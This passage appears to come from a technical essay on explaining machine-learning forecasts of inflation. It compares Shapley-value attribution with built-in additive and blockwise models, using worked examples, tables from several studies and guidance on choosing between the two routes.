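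For ridge regression, this follows from the formula for the coefficients. Let $X$ have one row per past date and one column per predictor, and let $y$ contain the past outcomes, all measured from their means. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the coefficients and the forecast for today's predictors $x$ are

$$\hat\beta = (X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}X'y, \qquad \hat y = x\hat\beta = \underbrace{x(X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}X'}_{w}\,y$$

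The row $w$ contains one weight for each past date. To see what the weights measure, note that

$$(X'X + \lambda I)X' = X'XX' + \lambda X' = X'(XX' + \lambda I)$$

where the two identity matrices $I$ have different sizes. Multiplying by both inverses gives $(X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}X' = X'(XX' + \lambda I)^{-1}$, so that

$$w = xX'(XX' + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The entries of $xX'$ measure how similar today is to each past date. The inverse adjusts for how similar the past dates are to one another, so that ten nearly identical quarters do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

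Suppose the history consists of two months. In month A, $e$ and $g$ were both 2 and inflation was 3 points above its mean. In month B, $e$ was 2, $g$ was −2 and inflation was 1 point above its mean. With $\lambda = 8$, the coefficients are 0.5 for $e$ and 0.25 for $g$. If $e = 2$ and $g = 0$ today, the forecast is 1 point above the mean. This 1 point can be split exactly by predictor or by date. The split by predictor attributes all of it to expectations ($e$). The split by date gives each month a weight of 0.25, so A contributes 0.75 points and B contributes 0.25.

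Weights can be negative. If $e$ and $g$ are both −2 today, month A has a weight of −0.5 and the forecast is 1.5 points below the mean. The regression treats today as the opposite of month A and assumes inflation will be the opposite too.

For a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum, the analyst uses the outputs of the layer before it as the predictors in a ridge regression, with the penalty that brings the regression's forecasts closest to the network's. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that the match is always better than 99 percent and takes less than two seconds to find. The regression shows which past dates the network treats as similar to today, but not which predictors make them similar.

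In a random forest, each tree gives equal weight to the past dates in the same leaf as today. If the leaf holds five months, each gets a weight of 0.2. The forest averages these weights over its trees. The averaged weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes and can't fall outside their range. Boosted trees need a more complicated calculation because each tree fits the errors of the previous ones.

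### Why the models missed inflation in 2020

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fitted seven models to data from 1961 to 2019 and examined their forecasts of US inflation for the third quarter of 2020, just after the first lockdowns. Actual inflation was 4.5 percent. Every model forecast less, and some forecast about −5 percent. The table describes the weights of five of the models.

| Model | Share of the 5% of quarters with the largest weights | Sum of all weights | Sum of negative weights |
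|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 3.18 | −0.13 |
| Hemisphere Neural Network | 0.18 | 0.43 | −2.41 |
| Ridge regression | 0.16 | 1.00 | −5.27 |

All the models gave too much weight to the financial crisis of 2008–09, when output and oil prices also collapsed. The ordinary neural network gave more than 20 percent to the first quarter of 2009 alone. Its weights add up to 3.18, so it also magnified the past values it drew on. The Hemisphere Neural Network and ridge regression also mistakenly gave negative weights to the inflation surge of the late 1970s, as if the conditions of early 2020 were its opposite, which pushed their forecasts further down.

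Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst who saw these weights in 2020 could have removed the implausible contributions, which would have lifted both forecasts out of deflation. However, removing a date's contribution leaves the other weights unchanged, while refitting the model without that date changes them. Suppose two past quarters had the same predictor values as today, and that the sum of squares of those values is 4. With $\lambda = 4$, each quarter has a weight of one third. Removing one quarter's contribution leaves the other's weight at one third, but refitting without it raises the other's weight to one half. The financial crisis covers several similar quarters, so an analyst who deletes only the most implausible one may change the forecast by more than the evidence justifies. Refitting without the whole episode is a better test, and it guards against removing only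 the analogies the analyst dislikes.

A date with a large weight can still contribute little to the forecast. For GDP growth at the end of 2009, the models gave high weights to earlier recoveries, but growth in those recoveries was close to its average, so they hardly moved the forecast. A chart for policymakers should therefore show both the weights and each weight multiplied by that date's deviation from the mean.

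The same caution applies to newer models with weights on past dates. *LGB+* includes a variant that alternates between trees and straight lines, and its weights on past dates split into a linear part and a tree part that still add up to the forecast. *Macro-aware time series forecasting via hierarchical mixed-frequency attention models* (2026) describes a neural network that makes daily investment decisions and produces attention weights, which indicate how much the network draws on each past month of macroeconomic data. These weights apply to the network's internal summary of each month, which then passes through further nonlinear steps. They do not multiply past outcomes or add up to the decision, so a month with a large attention weight may have had little effect on the decision.

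## Comparing the two routes on the same forecast

A forecaster can fit an unrestricted model and explain it afterwards, or fit a model whose equation already contains the attributions. The small model shows how the two routes differ when there is no estimation error. When the predictors are independent and $e$ and $g$ both equal 2, the forecast is 7 and the average forecast is 2, which leaves 5 points to explain.

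| Method | Forecast | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ | Joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7 | 3 | 2 | none |
| Additive model with a pair term | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Varying coefficient on expectations | 7 | 4 | 1 | none |
| Varying coefficient on tightness | 7 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Additive model without a pair term | 5 | 2 | 1 | none |

The first four rows are exact explanations of the same equation and differ only in where the 2-point interaction goes. Shapley values split it in half, the pair term keeps it separate, and a varying coefficient gives all of it to the predictor that the coefficient multiplies. The other predictor gets whatever the varying constant adds to the average forecast.

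The two varying-coefficient rows match the two orders in which the predictors' values can become known, so the Shapley values are the average of the rows. The larger number in each row, 4 in one and 3 in the other, is also how far the forecast would fall if only the corresponding predictor returned to normal. These sum to 7, so an attribution that adds up to 5 can't include both.

The additive model in the last row drops the interaction and forecasts 5. Its credits add up exactly to that forecast, so a reader who sees only the credits can't tell that 2 points are missing. To find that out, the reader would have to compare the model's accuracy with that of a less restricted model.

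Building attributions into estimation therefore still requires choosing a convention, but the modeller does so when writing the specification, whereas an analyst who uses Shapley values does so after fitting the model. Choosing early makes it harder to pick the convention that gives the most convenient story. But a reader who learns that "expectations added 4 points" may take the number as a finding, even though half of it comes from the decision to let the coefficient on expectations vary.

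### Why the two routes can agree

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that each value function corresponds to one way of writing the forecast as a sum. The sum has a constant, a term for each predictor, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all the predictors. The term for a group $S$ is

$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

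where $L$ runs over all the coalitions inside $S$. For the pair in the small model this gives 7 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 2. Each predictor's Shapley value is then its own term plus an equal share of every larger term it belongs to:

$$\phi_j = f_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} f_{jk} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k,l} f_{jkl} + \dots$$

Conversely, any way of writing the forecast as such a sum implies a value function, in which a coalition's value is the total of the terms that involve only its members. For example, the uncentred version of the small model, $1 + 0.5(e+1)(g+2)$, has no terms for single predictors. Knowing only one predictor then has the same value as knowing neither, and the Shapley values are 3 and 3, measured from a constant of 1. Someone who reads attributions off that equation has chosen a value function, perhaps without noticing.

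When a model has no interactions, its marginal Shapley values equal the centred built-in terms, as proved earlier. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by fitting an additive model to census data on travel and estimating its Shapley values with KernelSHAP. For the predictor they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the fitted curve.

Conditional Shapley values agree with the built-in terms only if the predictors are independent. For example, if $e$ and $g$ have a correlation of 0.8 and both equal 2, the built-in contributions to the additive forecast $2 + e + 0.5g$ are 2 and 1. The conditional Shapley values are 1.6 and 1.4, because each predictor also gets credit for what it reveals about the other.

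*InstaSHAP* uses this link to propose fitting an additive model to the same data and trusting the Shapley values if that model is as accurate as the unrestricted one. Failing this test is more informative than passing it. For the conditional Shapley values the paper uses, the test is too lenient when predictors are correlated. The forecast in the last example is additive and would pass, but its conditional values don't match its terms. The paper's theorems are consistent with this, since they show that additive models can represent more functions than conditional Shapley values can describe faithfully. For marginal Shapley values, the test can have low power, because an additive model can miss an interaction between correlated predictors and lose almost no accuracy.

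Shapley values alone also can't show whether a model has interactions. The additive model $2 + 1.5e + g$ forecasts 7 when both predictors are 2, and its Shapley values are 3 and 2, as in the small model. But if the labour market returned to normal, the additive forecast would fall to 5 and the small model's to 4.

The analyst can fix this without changing the model by reporting pair terms next to the single ones. For the small model, this gives the same 2, 1 and 2 as the additive model with a pair term. Nine groups have only 36 pairs, and the analyst can calculate their terms from the 512 coalitions already computed for the Shapley values. Interactions among many predictors are harder to estimate. In a test with a known function, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, even with up to a million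 samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed simpler effects that did not exist.

### Two accounts of the inflation rise after the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe's Hemisphere Neural Network and a 2026 model from the European Central Bank both explain the rise in US inflation after the pandemic, but they use different routes.

Goulet Coulombe estimated the Hemisphere Neural Network, whose attributions are built in, on data through 2019 and then applied it to the pandemic quarters. The paper's abstract attributes the upswing of 2021 first to a jump in the expectations block and then to a strongly positive output gap. A later passage reverses the order, with a mild push from activity followed by a larger one from expectations, so the sequence of the two causes is uncertain.

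Goulet Coulombe also shuffled each input to see which ones the blocks relied on. For the gap, average hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies mattered most, while GDP and the unemployment rate hardly mattered. The expectations block relied most on a household survey. It also used producer prices, which accelerated faster in the third quarter of 2020 than at any time since 1960.

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-$\pi^*$*, takes the post-hoc route. The model estimates trend inflation, the slow-moving part of inflation, from 122 monthly indicators. Each month a neural network turns the indicators into a number $\tau_t$, and the trend $\pi^*_t$ moves slightly towards it:

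$$\pi^*_t = 0.995\,\pi^*_{t-1} + 0.005\,\tau_t$$

The trend is a weighted sum of past values of $\tau_t$, so the Shapley values of $\tau_t$ for nine groups of indicators can be added up to decompose the trend exactly.

Montes-Galdón estimates two trends, each with two architectures. The current trend best fits inflation in the same month, and the forward-looking trend best predicts inflation over the next twelve months. The encoder architecture uses only the current month's indicators, while the attention architecture averages them with those of earlier months, giving more weight to recent and similar months. The table shows contributions, in percentage points, to each trend's rise from January 2019 to its peak, for the versions that let the size of inflation surprises vary over time.

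| Group | Current trend, encoder | Current trend, attention | Forward-looking trend, encoder | Forward-looking trend, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.08 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Real activity | 1.45 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Money and credit | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| All other groups | 0.72 | −0.99 | −0.54 | 0.12 |
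| Total rise | 5.12 | 5.34 | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The columns don't add up exactly, because the total includes a small change that would have happened with all indicators at their medians.

The employment group accounts for 41 percent of the rise in the current trend with the encoder and 52 percent with the attention architecture. The results differ more within the group. Payrolls and vacancies add to the rise in both, but the unemployment rate and benefit claims subtract 0.26 points with the encoder and add 1.39 with attention.

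The encoder attributes the forward-looking trend mainly to real activity and employment, while the attention architecture attributes it mainly to money and credit. They differ because they use past data differently. Money and credit surged in the spring of 2020, well before inflation rose. The encoder registers the surge only in the months when it happened, but the attention architecture keeps it in its average for several months more. When Montes-Galdón limited the money and credit indicators to the current month, their contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points.

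Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the disagreement. Each estimate averages five networks trained from different starting values. The contribution of money and credit ranged from 0.41 to 1.34 points across the encoder networks and from 2.55 to 2.96 points across the attention networks.

Forecast accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement either. In forecasts made from December 2020 to November 2023, the two architectures in the table did not differ significantly in accuracy at the 5 percent level. In the versions that hold the size of surprises constant, the encoder was significantly better at forecasting the next twelve months. That is some evidence for the encoder's explanation, but it comes from a single episode and 36 overlapping forecasts. Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as model uncertainty.

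The two studies don't compete directly on whether expectations or employment caused the inflation, because the Hemisphere Neural Network explains a forecast of next quarter's inflation, while Deep-$\pi^*$ explains a slow trend. Deep-$\pi^*$ also has no expectations group to which the trend could be attributed. Past inflation enters it through a separate equation that the Shapley values don't cover, whereas in the Hemisphere Neural Network it belongs to the expectations block. In both accounts, a tight labour market, and job vacancies in particular, helped push inflation up.

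Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a blockwise model of boosted trees that attributes the UK surge to strong supply effects, a positive contribution from demand and a higher trend. Neither US model has a supply block.

### Stability and the freedom to change the question

Refitting the model can change the attributions under either route. Montes-Galdón re-estimated Deep-$\pi^*$ every month during the inflation surge, so the attributions available in June 2022 can be compared with the later ones for the same period. The table shows contributions to the change in the forward-looking trend from January 2019 to June 2022.

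| Group | Encoder, data to June 2022 | Encoder, data to December 2025 | Attention, data to June 2022 | Attention, data to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5.55 | 1.66 | 5.03 | −0.27 |
| Money and credit | 1.63 | 0.32 | 2.63 | 2.54 |
| Total change in the trend | 8.56 | 1.32 | 8.91 | 1.91 |

A policymaker in June 2022 would have heard that employment was by far the largest driver of the forward-looking trend. In the later estimate from the attention architecture, employment lowered that trend slightly. The Shapley values were exact both times, but the network had changed. In 2021 it had learned that rising inflation follows a tightening labour market. Inflation then fell in the second half of 2022 while the labour market stayed tight, and the later estimates gave employment less weight. The forward-looking trend is also especially uncertain at the end of a sample because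 the inflation it is meant to predict hasn't happened yet. The current trend was steadier, and employment was its main driver both in real time and in the later estimates.

Goulet Coulombe's output gap kept its shape when he estimated it on samples ending at different dates, although adding the pandemic quarters dampened its movements in 2020 and 2021. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that built-in attributions are more stable, because he tested the path of the gap and not the attribution of a forecast at the end of a sample, where the Deep-$\pi^*$ account changed most.

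Post-hoc attribution has a clear advantage when the forecaster wants to change the groups or the reference values. Montes-Galdón split employment into three parts, merged it with money and credit, and replaced the reference medians with averages from 2010 to 2019, all without refitting any of the 40 networks. The new reference values changed no group's contribution to the rise by more than 0.52 points. In a blockwise model, moving a series to another block means estimating a new model, whose forecast may differ from the one the forecaster wanted to explain.

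When there are few groups, the two routes take about the same computing time, because most of it goes into training. One encoder network takes 5 to 15 minutes to train, and one attention network takes 17 to 27. The Hemisphere Neural Network trains much faster, largely because each run makes at most 500 passes through the data, compared with 60,000 for each Deep-$\pi^*$ network.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

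Recent comparisons on standard datasets find that interpretable models often lose little accuracy when choosing between categories, but lose more when predicting a number. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines, which add up curves and a few pair terms, had the best average rank of six methods on 40 datasets. They averaged 2.75, against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, two widely used boosting programs. The differences were small, and on the 24 real datasets LightGBM was slightly ahead, scoring 0.9094 against about 0.908 for explainable boosting machines and XGBoost.

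*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested whether any competitor beat the explainable boosting machine by more than a preset margin of 0.005, and none did. In the same study, the explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to run on 88,413 people, while TabICL, a pre-trained network similar to TabPFN, took more than 19 minutes. Post-hoc attribution multiplies such differences because it needs many forecasts to explain each one. At TabICL's speed, the 34 million forecasts needed to explain 671 months with nine groups and 100 background rows would take about five days.

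*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) is less favourable to readable models. XGBoost beat a purely additive model on 12 of 14 datasets with a numerical target, but on only 5 of 10 with a categorical one. The paper's model gives a predictor different curves under different conditions, such as one curve for expectations in tight labour markets and another in slack ones. On the numerical-target datasets where XGBoost was ahead, curves with a single condition closed a median of 17 percent of the gap, and curves with up to three conditions closed 49 percent. The added curves recover some of the lost accuracy and each remains readable, but the reader has more of them to look at.

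A model can also keep its unrestricted part and add readable curves to it. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) does this with a Transformer and reports accuracy comparable to an ordinary Transformer's on eight datasets. The curves show only each predictor's separate effect, so the interactions still need a post-hoc explanation.

None of these benchmarks resembles a macroeconomic panel, and the evidence from inflation forecasting is mixed. Goulet Coulombe's networks had errors 10 to 25 percent smaller than an autoregression's between 2008 and 2021, but only after he left out 2020, when they forecast far too little inflation. An ordinary network given the same data picked up the 2021 rise in inflation but produced volatile forecasts that were either too high or too low.

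Montes-Galdón tested the opposite restriction, replacing the network in Deep-$\pi^*$ with a single linear layer. For the current trend, the linear version's root mean squared error was 2 percent larger one month ahead and 14 percent larger over twelve months. For the forward-looking trend, it was 4 percent larger one month ahead and the same over twelve months. The linear version also attributed most of the rise in both trends to employment, but through large contributions that offset one another. Employment added 4.42 points to the forward-looking trend and housing subtracted 3.68, whereas their contributions in the encoder were 1.84 and −0.41. This makes the linear version's explanation of the episode less plausible, although its equation is easier to read. The linear version also lacked dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training, so the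 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

### Which route to choose

The choice depends first on what the forecaster wants to know.

| Question | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| Why does this forecast differ from the average or from last month's? | Shapley values for groups of predictors |
| How much did each of a fixed list of economic drivers contribute, in every report? | A blockwise additive model |
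| Does the effect of one predictor depend on another? | A pair term or a varying coefficient, or post-hoc pair terms |
| What would the forecast be if a predictor changed? | Run the model with the changed value |
| What drives a model that someone else has already fitted? | Post-hoc attribution |

The number of predictors and the length of the sample narrow the choice further. These boundaries are rough.

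- **Up to about 20 predictors and a few hundred dates.** An additive model with a handful of pair terms is readable, and exact Shapley values for an unrestricted model are feasible too. The forecaster can fit both and compare them.
- **Hundreds of predictors and a few hundred dates.** One curve per predictor is too many to read, and 671 months can't support separate estimates for the 7,381 pairs that 122 predictors form. Both routes then work best with groups, either as blocks in the model or as players in the Shapley calculation. A linear model with shrinkage should also be among the candidates.
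- **Many thousands of observations,** as with hourly electricity demand or individual trades. An unrestricted model has enough data to learn interactions, so post-hoc attribution is the natural starting point. It can also lead to a simpler model: the short equation that Naviglio and Lillo derived from their network beat a linear model and depended less than the network on how many lags they included.

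When both routes are feasible, the forecaster should decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a readable model, then check whether the loss is within that margin. With macroeconomic data, the check may be inconclusive. Suppose the difference between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of half the average squared error, and 30 years of overlapping twelve-month forecasts contain about as much information as 30 independent observations. The standard error of the average difference is then 9 percent of the average squared error, so a loss of 5 percent can't be distinguished from no loss.

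When the data can't show which model is better, I would not choose by the point estimate of accuracy. If the main readers are a committee that needs the same categories every month, the blockwise model is the better default, provided its blocks match categories the committee already uses. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and coauthors in which people used additive models more accurately, and with less mental effort, than post-hoc tools. The forecaster can still compute Shapley values for an unrestricted model, using the same groups. If the two explanations disagree about the main driver, the committee should see both.
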